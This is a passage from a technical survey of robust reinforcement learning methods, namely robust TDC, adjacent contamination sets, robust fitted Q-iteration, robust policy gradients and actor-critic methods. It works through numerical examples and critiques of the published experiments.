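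Divergence can occur even with two states and one adjustable weight w. Suppose there is only one action, and the function gives state A the value w and state B the value 3w. Under the nominal kernel, the process moves from B to A and then stays in A. The reward is 1.4 in A and −18.6 in B, the discount factor is 0.95, and the contamination level R is 0.1. In the worst case, the process jumps to B with probability 0.1 at every step, which gives robust values of −10 for A and −30 for B. The weight w = −10 represents both exactly.

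A learner that starts in A never leaves it. While w is negative, B has the lower value, and each update moves w towards

1.4 + 0.95 × (0.9w + 0.1 × 3w) = 1.4 + 1.14w

At w = −11 this target is −11.14, so w falls away from −10 towards minus infinity. At w = −9 the target is −8.86, so w rises. Once w is positive, A has the lower value, and the target no longer includes a jump to B. Then w settles at 28, the value of A without robustness.

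Samples from the nominal kernel never start in B, but a tenth of those from the worst-case kernel would. In B the value is 3w and its target is −18.6 + 1.14w, so these updates would pull w back towards −10 strongly enough to outweigh the updates in A.

Wang and Zou call this the "off-transition-kernel" setting, by analogy with off-policy learning, where a learner evaluates one policy with data from another. Leemon Baird showed in 1995 that off-policy updates can diverge with function approximation. A common remedy, importance sampling, weights each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. It doesn't help here because the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities.

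### Robust TDC: descending a smoothed error

Wang and Zou published robust TDC alongside contamination Q-learning. Robust TDC extends temporal-difference learning with gradient correction (TDC), an established off-policy method, and uses gradient descent to avoid divergence. It estimates the robust values of a fixed policy under a contamination set, using a weighted sum of features, and doesn't improve the policy.

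Applying the robust Bellman update to a weighted sum of features usually gives a function that cannot be written as a weighted sum of those features. The algorithm therefore projects the result onto the nearest weighted sum and minimises the squared distance between this projection and the current values. This distance, called the "mean squared projected robust Bellman error", weights each state by how often the policy visits it under the nominal kernel.

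Gradient descent needs a smooth error, but the minimum over states has a kink wherever a different state becomes the worst. Wang and Zou replace the minimum with

−(1/ϱ) log Σ exp(−ϱ V(s))

where the sum runs over all states and ϱ controls the sharpness. (In the paper's costs, this is a smoothed maximum.) The smoothed minimum is at most (log S)/ϱ below the true one, which changes the robust values by at most γR/(1 − γ) times that amount. With 16 states, γ = 0.95, R = 0.1 and ϱ = 10, the change is at most 0.53. A larger ϱ reduces it, but makes the error less smooth and increases the constants in the convergence bound.

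Even with smoothing, the learner must evaluate V in every state at each step to compute the minimum, so robust TDC saves memory but can't handle a continuous state space in this form.

The gradient also contains a product of two averages. Estimating both from the same sample would bias the gradient estimate, and a single trajectory doesn't provide a second independent next state. The algorithm therefore keeps a second weight vector that tracks one of the averages, much as DRQ tracks the averages inside its square root.

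In the two-state example, ignoring the smoothing, the error is (1.4 + 0.14w)² for negative w and (1.4 − 0.05w)² for positive w. Descent from w = −11 now leads back to −10. But the error is also zero at w = 28, and a learner that starts with a positive weight ends up there. That weight gives B a value of 84 instead of −30, but the error doesn't include this mistake because the nominal process never visits B.

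The convergence guarantee allows such outcomes because it only ensures convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. After T steps with both step sizes proportional to 1/√T, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen step is of order (log T)/√T. Reducing this bound tenfold from its value at 10,000 steps takes about 2.6 million steps. The rate matches that of ordinary TDC with non-linear functions.

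Wang and Zou compared robust and ordinary TDC on the four-by-four FrozenLake grid, with five random features and a discount factor of 0.9. As in their Q-learning experiments, random jumps disturbed only training, so the test environment lay outside the contamination set. They computed the squared gradient in the undisturbed game for 30 runs. Robust TDC converged much faster and varied less than ordinary TDC, which sometimes diverged when the mismatch was large.

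This measure favours robust TDC because it uses the gradient of the robust error, which ordinary TDC doesn't try to minimise. Ordinary TDC also converges in theory with suitable step sizes, so the constant steps of 0.1 and 0.5 may have contributed to the divergence. The experiment doesn't measure how accurate the learned values were.

### Contamination limited to neighbouring states

The minimum over all states is often unrealistic as well as hard to compute. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone, which a gust of wind can push to a nearby position but not to an arbitrary one. Their adjacent contamination set lets nature send the process only to neighbours of the current state, meaning states that some action can reach from it in one step under the nominal kernel. The target becomes

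r + γ(1 − R) V(s′) + γR × (lowest V among the neighbours of s)

The last term is still the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't directly affect which action the agent chooses. But it now differs between states, which makes the agent avoid dangerous places. If a square at the bottom of a cliff is worth −100 and the worst neighbour of any square away from the edge is worth −10, then with γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1 the term makes a square at the edge worth about 9 less than a square further away. Under the ordinary contamination set, the term is the same in every state, so the policy is the nominal optimum for a shorter horizon.

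The set also protects against some errors that KL and chi-square sets leave out. Even if every action has a deterministic outcome, the set still allows an action to lead to the outcomes of the other actions.

The tabular version, ARQ-Learning, keeps a list of the neighbours it has observed for each state. It has the same sample bound as contamination Q-learning, provided the recorded neighbours include the worst one. Hwang and Hong acknowledge that these lists make the algorithm partly model-based and take too much memory in large problems.

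For large problems they add a second, "pessimistic" agent, whose reward is the negative of the original. At each step,

1. the robust agent acts in the current state s and observes r and s′;
2. the pessimistic agent also acts in s and observes its own next state x′;
3. the robust agent uses the target r + γ(1 − R)V(s′) + γR V(x′);
4. both agents continue from s′.

The state x′ is always a neighbour of s, so the learner doesn't need a list of neighbours or a search. But it needs a simulator that can return to s for the second action, because a single run of a real system can't do this.

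The pessimistic agent only approximates the worst neighbour. It looks for the state where continuing to act badly would do the most damage, whereas the formula needs the state that is worst for the robust agent. For example, a narrow bridge might be worth −5 to the robust agent but −50 to the pessimistic agent, which tries to fall off, while a dead end is worth −20 to both. The pessimistic agent would choose the bridge, but the formula needs the dead end. When actions have random outcomes, the pessimistic agent also can't pick a single next state, so the target contains the average outcome of a bad action instead of the worst neighbour's value.

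Hwang and Hong combined this idea with two deep algorithms. PR-DQN extends DQN, and PR-DDPG extends DDPG, a method for continuous actions. Their experiments tested the following changes:

| Version | Tasks | Change at test time | Baselines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabular | FrozenLake, CliffWalking | random actions | Q-learning, contamination Q-learning |
| PR-DQN | classic control | random actions, changed physical parameters | DQN, DQN with the ordinary contamination set |
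| PR-DDPG | simulated robots | random actions | DDPG, DDPG with the ordinary contamination set |

The random-action tests lie inside the adjacent set as long as the probability of a random action is at most R, because a random action always leads to a neighbour. The tests with changed parameters lie outside the set because motion in these control tasks is deterministic. If a change alters the next state, the original next state has probability zero, but every member of the set gives it a probability of at least 1 − R.

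In CliffWalking, ordinary Q-learning learned a path along the cliff edge, while the new tabular methods learned a safer one. Contamination Q-learning failed to learn a robust route. Hwang and Hong argue that it overestimated the danger everywhere instead of associating it with the squares near the cliff, which is consistent with its penalty being the same in every state. PR-DQN and PR-DDPG achieved higher rewards than the baselines in some disturbed tasks, but the standard algorithms could do better without a disturbance.

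The two agents made training slower. On the three robots, PR-DDPG took between 1.6 and 2.5 times as long as DDPG:

| Robot | DDPG (seconds) | PR-DDPG (seconds) | DDPG with ordinary contamination (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | 11,415 | 28,619 | 14,325 |
| Hopper | 16,915 | 26,845 | 13,823 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,512 | 27,028 | 13,693 |

Another experiment raises doubts about what the second agent contributes. Hwang and Hong replaced it with an untrained one that picked a neighbour at random, and PR-DDPG performed about as well. They take this as evidence that the method is stable even when the pessimistic agent is poor. But with a random neighbour, the target no longer describes a worst case. It is close to the ordinary target for an environment that, with probability R, replaces the chosen action with a random one. The robot tests use the same kind of disturbance, so ordinary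 DDPG trained with random actions might have done equally well, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

### Robust fitted Q-iteration from a fixed dataset

A learner with only a fixed dataset can't try another action in a given state, or even sample another next state for the same state-action pair. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) designed robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) for this setting, using total variation (TV) uncertainty sets. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration computes a target for every transition in the dataset, fits a new Q-function to the targets by least squares, and repeats.

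Computing the TV dual form requires the lowest value of any state. Panaganti and colleagues avoid searching for it by assuming a fail-state, which gives no reward and which the process never leaves under any kernel in the set. An example is a robot that has fallen and cannot get up. If rewards are non-negative, the fail-state has the lowest value, which is zero.

The dual form also needs a cap for every state-action pair. In a large dataset most pairs occur at most once, so the learner can't fit each cap separately. RFQI instead learns a function g(s,a) that predicts the cap, which lets similar pairs share information. In each round, with radius σ, the learner

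1. fits g by minimising the average of (g(s,a) − V(s′))₊ − (1 − σ)g(s,a) over the dataset;
2. fits the next Q-function to the targets r + γ[(1 − σ)g(s,a) − (g(s,a) − V(s′))₊].

Apart from a term that doesn't depend on g, the loss in step 1 is the one statisticians use to estimate quantiles. At σ = 0.2 the best g(s,a) is the 80th percentile of the next-state value, the same threshold that Jiao and Li's algorithm finds by counting. Both steps average over transitions without applying a root or logarithm to the result, so one next state per state-action pair is enough.

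In the running example, the next-state values 10, 4 and 0 have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Setting g to the 80th percentile, 10, makes the next-state parts of the three possible targets 8, 2 and −2. Their probability-weighted average is 5.2, the correct worst case. A poor g makes the targets too low on average; g = 4 would give 2.8.

### What the dataset and the functions have to cover

The guarantee for RFQI rests on three further assumptions:

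- **Coverage.** No policy visits any state-action pair under the nominal kernel more than a fixed number of times as often as the pair appears in the dataset.
- **Completeness.** The robust Bellman update of any Q-function in the chosen class is close to another function in the class.
- **Dual realisability.** For every Q-function in the class, the class of functions for g contains a nearly optimal one.

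The coverage assumption concerns only the nominal kernel, although the policy must perform well under other kernels. This is enough because the dual form uses nominal next states, and the only other state needed for the worst case is the fail-state, whose value is known. Completeness is harder to check, and a larger function class may violate it, because the class must also represent the update of each added function.

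If these assumptions hold exactly, the number of samples that suffices for the final policy's robust value to be within ε of the optimum is, ignoring constants,

C log(|F||G|) / (σ² ε² (1 − γ)⁶)

Here |F| and |G| are the numbers of functions in the two classes, and C is the square of the ratio in the coverage assumption. If a policy spends all its time on pairs that make up 1% of the dataset, C is at least 10,000. If the function classes don't satisfy the assumptions exactly, some error remains no matter how much data there is.

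The factor 1/σ² is probably an artefact of the analysis, like the similar factor in the early KL bounds. The analysis lets g take values up to 2/(σ(1 − γ)), but the best cap never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value.

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on CartPole and on simulated robots, including the one-legged Hopper. The CartPole dataset contained 100,000 transitions from a trained policy that took random actions 30% of the time. RFQI uses data from only one model, whereas the soft-robust baselines collect data online from several.

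| Task | Change at test time | Baselines | Inside the TV set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | random actions | fitted Q-iteration, DQN, soft-robust DQN | yes, at 40% random actions and radius 0.5 |
| CartPole | force on the cart, length of the pole | the same | no |
| Hopper | stiffness of the leg joint | fitted Q-iteration, TD3, soft-robust DDPG | no |

On CartPole with a 40% chance of a random action, RFQI earned 75% more reward than fitted Q-iteration. Soft-robust DQN performed about as well as RFQI. On Hopper, RFQI kept almost its full reward under small changes in stiffness, and under larger changes its reward fell more slowly than that of fitted Q-iteration and TD3.

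Random actions change each next-state distribution by a TV distance of at most 0.4, so the first test lies within the radius of 0.5. The other tests fall outside it because these simulators are deterministic, so even a small change in the force produces a TV distance of 1. The uncertainty set therefore doesn't explain RFQI's advantage under changed physics, which is an empirical result. The theorem guarantees little for the first test either, because the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶ alone is 10¹² at the γ = 0.99 used in the experiments.

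Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, argue that in large state spaces, TV uncertainty sets around every state-action pair often include transitions that would never occur, which makes the policy too cautious. They assume that the nominal kernel is a mixture of d known kernels with unknown weights, and allow only the weights to vary.

For instance, the nominal probabilities in the running example could be an equal mixture of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). If nature can shift up to 0.2 of the weight to the second distribution, the worst-case value is 6.32. The smallest TV set that contains the same distributions has a radius of 0.12 and a worst-case value of 6.0. For a fixed dataset of K trajectories with H steps each, Liu and Xu prove that the policy's loss under TV-limited weights is at most of order dH²/√K times a coverage factor.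 The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, but the method requires the d component kernels in advance. For KL-limited weights, the bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with H.

### Exploring when the bad states never appear

An online learner collects its own data, so it must choose actions that reveal what it doesn't yet know. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, study this problem for a learner that interacts with the nominal environment in episodes of fixed length. They measure progress by robust regret, which is the gap between the optimal robust value and the robust value of the learner's policy, summed over episodes.

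With a total variation (TV) uncertainty set, the regret can keep growing at the same rate forever. Suppose the nominal kernel always leads to a state worth 10, but nature can instead send the process to a hidden state with probability 0.2. In the hidden state, one action is worth 8 and the other 0. A policy has robust value 9.6 if it picks the better action there and 8 if it picks the other. The learner never reaches the hidden state in training, so it can only guess. A random guess gives an average regret of 0.8 per episode, and more training does not reduce it.

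Other settings avoid this problem through their assumptions. A simulator can supply samples from the hidden state. For their single-trajectory guarantees, Jiao and Li assume that the behaviour policy visits every state-action pair, so no state is hidden. In RFQI, nature sends all the probability it removes to the fail-state, where the choice of action makes no difference.

Ghosh and colleagues assume that the kernels in the uncertainty set reach only next states that the nominal kernel can reach. KL and chi-square sets satisfy this assumption automatically, while TV sets need an additional condition. They note that without the assumption, online learning can require exponentially many samples.

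Even when the assumption holds, the important states may be extremely rare in training. Suppose the learner reaches a dangerous region only if twenty fair coin flips all come up heads. Under the nominal process, this happens about once in a million episodes. With a TV radius of 0.3, nature can raise the probability of heads to 0.8 on each flip and reach the region about once in 87 episodes, roughly 12,000 times as often. The learner has no data on which actions are safe in the region until it first gets there. Several earlier online methods assume a limit on this ratio between worst-case and nominal visits.

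The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, RFL-φ, handles φ-divergence sets (also called f-divergence sets), which include KL, chi-square and TV sets. Like RFQI, it learns the dual variable as a function and fits values to the resulting targets. To explore, it uses the fitting error to keep a set of value functions that are consistent with the data so far, and acts optimistically within this set, so it tries actions that might still turn out to be good. It therefore doesn't need a bonus for rarely visited state-action pairs, which would require a count for each pair.

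The regret bound depends on the robust Bellman-Eluder dimension. The Bellman residual of a value function is the difference between the function and its robust update, and it is zero everywhere only for the correct function. Roughly, the dimension counts how many times in a row a new policy can reveal a residual that did not show up in the data from earlier policies. If the dimension is small, a few well-chosen policies are enough to rule out all the wrong value functions.

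Ghosh and colleagues prove that the regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. The bound doesn't contain the number of states or actions, and they report that it gives near-optimal rates for tabular and linear problems. Rare states still delay learning, however. In the coin-flip example, every learner has to wait for its first visit to the dangerous region, so any valid bound must account for that delay.

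They also stress that an online learner has to perform acceptably while it is still training. Low robust regret helps because the nominal kernel belongs to the uncertainty set, so a policy's expected reward in training is never below its robust value.

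## Policy gradients under contamination sets

The control algorithms so far learn action values and choose the action with the highest value. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly. They suit problems where the maximum over actions is hard to compute, such as controlling a robot whose action is a set of motor torques, or where the policy must take a particular form.

The policy has adjustable parameters θ, for example the weights of a neural network, and chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s). Its expected return J(θ) is its value averaged over the possible start states. The gradient ∇J lists the slope of J with respect to each parameter, and the method repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in that direction. Without robustness, the gradient is

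∇J = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) Σ Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

The sums run over states and actions, Q(s,a) is the policy's own Q-function, and d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s. A step along the gradient makes actions with high Q-values more likely, with the most weight on the states the policy visits most. The learner can estimate the outer sum by running the policy, which visits states with the right frequencies. In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates Q and the actor uses it to update the policy.

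Robustness causes two difficulties. First, the return becomes a minimum over transition kernels, which can have a kink, and therefore no gradient, where the worst-case kernel changes. Wang, Ho and Petrik add that the robust return is neither convex nor concave in the policy, so the subgradients of convex optimisation don't exist either. Second, d and Q are now defined under the worst-case kernel, while the training runs follow the nominal one.

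Wang and Zou solved both problems for contamination sets in their 2022 paper on policy gradients. Their solution is easiest to follow by starting with the two parts of the robust return.

### The start states and the worst state

Recall that, under a contamination set, the robust value of a fixed policy is

V(s) = V_g(s) + (γR/(1 − γ)) × min V_g

where g is γ(1 − R) and V_g is the policy's ordinary value at discount factor g. The second part comes from the common term γR min V, which adds up to γR min V/(1 − g) over all steps. Taking the minimum over states on both sides of V(s) = V_g(s) + γR min V/(1 − g) gives min V = min V_g × (1 − g)/(1 − γ), and substituting this back gives the formula.

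The robust return is the average of this expression over the start states. The factor γR/(1 − γ) is the expected discounted number of times nature sends the process to the worst state. It equals 1.9 when γ = 0.95 and R = 0.1, so about a third of the total weight is on the start states and two thirds is on the worst state.

If the policy can choose freely in every state, one policy maximises both parts, so policy gradients and contamination Q-learning have the same solution. A restricted policy may have to trade one part off against the other. Suppose an agent can't tell states A and B apart, so it chooses action x with the same probability θ in both. Action x earns 1 in A and nothing in B, and action y earns 1 in B and nothing in A. The process starts in A, and both states are absorbing under the nominal kernel.

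| θ | V_g in A | V_g in B | Robust return from A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.72 | 5.17 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 10.00 |
| 0.75 | 5.17 | 1.72 | 8.45 |
| 1 | 6.90 | 0 | 6.90 |

Ordinary training with the shorter horizon maximizes only V_g in A, so it chooses θ = 1 and gets a robust return of 6.9. The best robust choice is the random policy θ = 0.5, which earns half a point per step in every state. Without the restriction that the agent can't tell the states apart, the optimal policy is deterministic. It plays x in A and y in B and earns 20 under any kernel, and training with the shorter horizon would find it too.

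Kinks matter because the best policy can lie at one, where the gradient doesn't exist. In the example, the best policy is at θ = 0.5. The robust return rises with slope 20 up to that point and falls with slope 6.2 beyond it, because the worst state changes from A to B.

### A gradient from nominal runs

Each part of the robust return is an ordinary value at discount factor g, so each has an ordinary gradient. Let G(x) be that gradient for runs that start from x. Then

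∇J = G(start) + (γR/(1 − γ)) × G(worst state)

In the example at θ = 0.6, the worst state is B. G is 6.9 for A and −6.9 for B, so the slope is 6.9 − 1.9 × 6.9 = −6.2. If several states tie for the lowest value, the learner may use any of them. Wang and Zou prove that the formula gives the true gradient for almost all parameter values. At the kinks it gives a Fréchet subgradient, a generalised slope that can be used even when the function isn't convex. The formula holds for any class of policies whose action probabilities change smoothly and at a limited rate with the parameters.

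The policy gradient formula uses robust Q-values instead of ordinary ones at discount factor g. The two differ by the same constant for every state and action, which does not change the direction of improvement because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1.

The learner can estimate both terms from runs under the nominal kernel alone, even though the return is defined under the worst-case kernel, which it never observes. A run under the worst-case kernel is made up of stretches that follow the nominal kernel, each starting in the initial state or the worst state. The learner can therefore generate worst-case experience by restarting the simulator in the state with the lowest estimated value. This method doesn't work for other uncertainty sets, and *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate inner loop to search for the worst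 kernel.

Wang and Zou criticise an earlier robust policy gradient, by Reazul Russel and colleagues, for ignoring that the worst-case kernel changes with the policy. This criticism seems wrong because, when the worst-case kernel is unique, its change has no first-order effect on the minimum, so the gradient can treat the kernel as fixed. Wang, Ho and Petrik do this in their method. The gradient must still be computed with the state visits and Q-values of the worst-case kernel. Wang and Zou also report that the earlier formula used ordinary Q-values, which would be a mistake.

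### When no small change helps

Following a gradient usually leads only to a stationary point, where no small change improves the return to first order. Wang and Zou prove that for contamination sets such a point is globally optimal under two conditions. The policy must have a separate, freely adjustable probability for every state-action pair (they call this direct parameterisation), and the training runs must start in every state with positive probability. If μ_min is now the smallest of these start probabilities, then

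optimal return − current return ≤ 1/((1 − γ) μ_min) × largest possible first-order gain

The first-order gain is the gradient's estimate of the improvement from switching to another policy. If no switch has a positive estimated gain, the right-hand side is zero and the current policy is optimal. This inequality is a Polyak-Łojasiewicz, or gradient dominance, condition.

It holds because, with direct parameterisation, the slope for π(a|s) is Q(s,a) times a positive weight for the state. If no change to a policy gives a first-order gain, the policy must use only the best actions in every state, as the robust Bellman equation requires. Crossing a kink changes the weights of the states but not the ranking of the actions, so the learner can't get stuck at one. In the two-state example, however, the probabilities in A and B are tied together, so a change of weights can reverse the direction of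 improvement.

The start condition is also needed because an agent may avoid a valuable state in which it currently acts badly. If no run ever starts in that state, its weight is zero, and the gradient never improves the agent's behaviour there. Wang and Zou therefore allow training to start from a wider distribution than the one used to measure performance. This makes the constant in the inequality large. With 100 equally likely start states and γ = 0.95, it is 2,000, so guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a first-order gain below 0.00005.

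With exact gradients and the same step-size conditions as in Q-learning, Wang and Zou show that the method converges to a global optimum with probability 1. They give no convergence rate, because standard rates for non-convex problems need a gradient that changes smoothly.

### Smoothing the minimum

To obtain a rate, they replace the minimum over states with the smoothed minimum from robust TDC, whose sharpness depends on ϱ. The gradient then averages G over all states instead of using only the worst one. The weights are proportional to exp(−ϱ V(s)), so the lowest-value states count most.

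A small ϱ makes the objective smoother but moves its optimum. In the two-state example, the smoothed optimum for ϱ = 1 is at θ = 0.585, where the true robust return is 9.47 instead of 10. For ϱ = 10, the optimum is at θ = 0.508 and the return is 9.95.

Wang and Zou set ϱ proportional to 1/ε to come within order ε of the best robust return. The gradient can then change 1/ε times as fast, so the steps must be correspondingly smaller. The method needs on the order of 1/ε³ steps, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary policy gradients. When R is zero, the two rates are the same.

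The theorem's constants are so large that its formula gives about 10²¹ steps for 100 equally likely start states, two actions, γ = 0.95, R = 0.1 and ε = 1. This reflects a loose analysis more than the behaviour of the algorithm.

The theorem also covers only the case in which smoothing is unnecessary. With direct parameterisation, ordinary policy gradients at discount factor g have no kinks and find the same optimal policy. Their 1/ε² rate carries over to the robust return, since the robust loss is at most a constant times the loss in V_g. Smoothing is useful for restricted policies, where there is a trade-off with the worst state, but a global optimum is not guaranteed for those policies.

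### A critic borrowed from Q-learning

Exact gradients require knowledge of the nominal kernel. For a learner that has only samples, Wang and Zou add a critic called robust TD. After observing the reward r and next state s′, it draws the next action a′ from the policy and moves Q(s,a) towards

r + γ(1 − R) Q(s′,a′) + γR min V

where V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's actions. This is the one-sample target of contamination Q-learning, with the policy's own next action in place of the best one. It is unbiased for the same reason.

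For each change to the policy, the learner

1. runs robust TD to estimate the Q-function of the current policy;
2. draws a random length T, which equals t with probability (1 − g)gᵗ, runs the policy for T steps from a start state and computes Σ Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)/(1 − g) in the final state;
3. repeats this from the state with the lowest estimated value and multiplies the result by γR/(1 − γ);
4. adds the two results, averages over M such pairs of runs and moves the parameters in that direction.

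Because the run length is random, the final state is a sample from the discounted state-visit distribution. At γ = 0.95 and R = 0.1, runs average about 6 steps, compared with 19 for an ordinary policy gradient at the same γ. However, step 3 requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state, whereas contamination Q-learning works on a single uninterrupted trajectory.

The value-based design supplied the smoothed minimum and, with no substantive change, the critic's target. It had no counterpart to the actor, so Wang and Zou had to derive the gradient, with its restarts from the worst state, and prove that following it leads to a global optimum.

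The smoothed actor-critic has a guarantee for direct parameterisation and a critic that stores a full table. It reaches an error of order ε with about 1/ε⁷ samples. The number of policy changes contributes 1/ε³, and each change needs about 1/ε⁴ samples for the critic. The critic has to be accurate to within ε² because the smoothed weights are very sensitive: with ϱ of order 1/ε, a value error of ε² already shifts them by a relative amount of order ε. (The published proof leaves one error term that shrinks only as √ε under its settings, but a standard inequality removes the term and preserves the rate.)

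Halving the error therefore requires 128 times as many samples, compared with 4 times for contamination Q-learning, which solves the same tabular problem. Later work suggests much of this gap comes from the policy update. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* uses the same one-sample estimate for contamination sets and needs about SA/ε² samples, ignoring logarithms and other factors. It updates the policy by mirror ascent, a variant of gradient ascent, and the number of updates grows only logarithmically. The paper maximises long-run average reward and assumes the process mixes well under every policy and kernel in the set, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

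Wang and Zou introduce the robust critic because Monte Carlo estimation, which averages the returns of complete runs, measures values only for the kernel that generates the runs. This isn't a real obstacle for contamination sets, because nominal runs at discount factor g give V_g and the decomposition supplies the rest. An ordinary critic at discount factor g would be enough, and the learner would need the minimum over states only to choose where to restart.

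This alternative could matter in large problems. Ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning converges for weighted sums of features when the data come from the policy itself, but robust TD doesn't always converge. In the two-state example from the previous section, the weight diverged to minus infinity. That example had only one action, so robust TD would make the same updates as robust Q-learning. Wang and Zou prove convergence only for a full table and note that function approximation may need further conditions.

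### Experiments on random problems and Taxi

Wang and Zou compared their methods with the ordinary versions on Taxi and on Garnet problems, which have randomly generated transition probabilities. They measured each policy by its estimated worst-case return over the contamination set.

| Method | Problem | Policy | Critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient | Garnet, 12 states and 6 actions | not specified | – |
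| Policy gradient | Garnet, 20 states and 10 actions | not specified | – |
| Policy gradient | Taxi | not specified | – |
| Actor-critic | Garnet, 30 states and 20 actions | neural network, 15 hidden neurons | neural network, 20 hidden neurons |
| Actor-critic | Garnet, 40 states and 15 actions | neural network | neural network |
| Actor-critic | Garnet, 30 states and 10 actions | direct | neural network, 20 hidden neurons |

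With R = 0, the robust and ordinary policy gradients performed the same, as expected. With R above zero, the robust methods reached higher worst-case returns. On the smallest Garnet problem, smoothing with ϱ = 1 did poorly, while larger values gave results close to those of the unsmoothed method. The robust actor-critic also did much better on Taxi than RARL, the adversarial training method that Wang and Zou had earlier compared with robust Q-learning. Wang and Zou present all results only as curves, with no table of scores.

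The Garnet comparisons are hard to interpret because of the rewards. The agent earns 1 for taking the first action in the first state or the second action in any other state, and 0 otherwise. A policy that follows this rule earns 1 at every step under any transition kernel, so it is optimal with or without robustness. Given enough training, the ordinary method should learn it too. A gap between the curves can therefore show that one method learns faster or that its network fits the rule better, but not that robustness requires a different policy.

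Taxi doesn't have this flaw, but its worst-case returns are rough estimates. For the policy gradient comparison, Wang and Zou estimated each return with 30 runs of robust TD, each using 200 samples. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so one run can update at most 200 of the 3,000 table entries. As in their Q-learning experiments, they also left out the most informative baseline, an ordinary method with discount factor γ(1 − R). None of the experiments isolates the case where the robust gradient should make a difference, in which a restricted policy has to give up return from the start states to protect the worst state.

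### Adding a constraint

Constraints create such a trade-off even when the policy can choose freely in every state. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) maximises the robust return while keeping the robust value of a second quantity, such as a drone's remaining battery charge, above a threshold. The method follows the gradient of the robust return plus λ times the robust value of the second quantity. It raises λ when the policy violates the constraint and lowers it otherwise.

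The two values can have different worst states, so their sum isn't the robust value of any single combined reward. The usual proof that a suitable λ recovers the constrained optimum therefore fails. Wang, Miao and Zou guarantee only a stationary point, after about 1/ε⁴ steps. The resulting policy violates the constraint by at most 2ε if λ settles below the upper limit the modeller sets for it. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* avoids this difficulty by using a fail state, which removes the worst-state term from both values.

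The experiments used a Garnet problem, an eight-by-eight FrozenLake and Taxi, at contamination levels of 0.2 and 0.3. The ordinary constrained method violated the constraint in the worst case. A heuristic that combined robust values with the ordinary policy gradient satisfied the constraint but earned less reward than the new method. For both the reward and the constraint, the heuristic weights states by how often the nominal model visits them, whereas the correct gradient gives extra weight to runs that start from the worst state for each. This difference affects how the policy balances reward against the constraint, so the comparison is better evidence for the robust gradient than the unconstrained Garnet tests are.

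## Actor-critic methods for general uncertainty sets

For most uncertainty sets other than contamination sets, the worst-case kernel changes the transition probabilities differently at each state-action pair, so restarting the simulator in the worst state doesn't produce worst-case runs. Actor-critic methods can still handle these sets by using the critic to estimate the robust value function.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

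The robust Q-function of a policy π solves

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × min over q in U(s,a) of Σ q(s′) V(s′), where V(s′) = Σ π(b|s′) Q(s′,b)

The only difference from robust Q-learning is that V averages the Q-values over the policy's actions instead of taking the largest. A tabular learner can compute either, so a critic can use the same methods to estimate the worst-case next-state value from nominal samples. These include the multilevel estimator, DRQ's running averages, and resampling for total variation (TV) sets, although their published convergence proofs are for the optimal Q-function.

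The critic has to average over actions before it computes the worst case. In the running example, the next-state values 10, 4 and 0 have nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the worst case over a TV set of radius 0.2 is 5.2. Suppose the policy in the best state chooses with equal probability between actions worth 12 and 8, which average to 10. If the critic used the Q-value of one sampled action as the next-state value, the possible outcomes would be 12, 8, 4 and 0. Nature would then move 0.2 of the probability from 12 to 0, and the estimate would fall to 4.8. This estimate is too low because it lets nature change the policy's action probabilities as well as the transition probabilities. Robust TD for contamination sets can use a sampled action because its worst case is linear in the nominal probabilities.

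A critic also has to estimate a Q-function that changes whenever the policy changes, whereas Q-learning estimates one fixed table.

### Updating each state from its robust Q-values

For a general rectangular uncertainty set, the gradient of the robust return with respect to π(a|s) is proportional to d(s)Q(s,a), where d is the state-visitation frequency and Q is the action value, both under the worst-case kernel. The critic estimates Q, but runs in the nominal environment don't provide d. Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, therefore consider this gradient hard to estimate for most sets. A learner could train in the worst-case environment, but they think this would go against the purpose of robustness.

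Their method, robust policy mirror descent, does without d. In each state, it chooses the action probabilities p that maximise

η Σ p(a) Q(s,a) − D(p, π(·|s))

where η is the step size and D is a penalty for moving away from the current probabilities. (The paper minimises costs, so its signs are reversed.) If D is the KL divergence, the update multiplies each current probability by exp(ηQ(s,a)) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

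The earlier example compared the uncertain action of the running example with one that always leads to a state worth 6.8. Under a TV radius of 0.2, the certain action has the higher worst-case value (5.44 against 5.20), although its mean is lower. If both actions start with probability 0.5 and η is 1, an update with robust values raises the probability of the certain action to 0.56, while an update with ordinary values lowers it to 0.40 (ignoring the reward and the discount factor). The actor follows the same rule in both cases, so the robustness comes only from the critic.

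With the KL penalty, this update is equivalent to the natural policy gradient for a softmax policy, which has one adjustable score per state-action pair and action probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The natural gradient measures the size of a policy change by how much the action probabilities change in each state, weighted by how often the policy visits that state. The factor d(s) therefore multiplies both the gain in a state and the penalty for changing the policy there, so it cancels as long as it is positive.

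### Why the unknown visits do no harm

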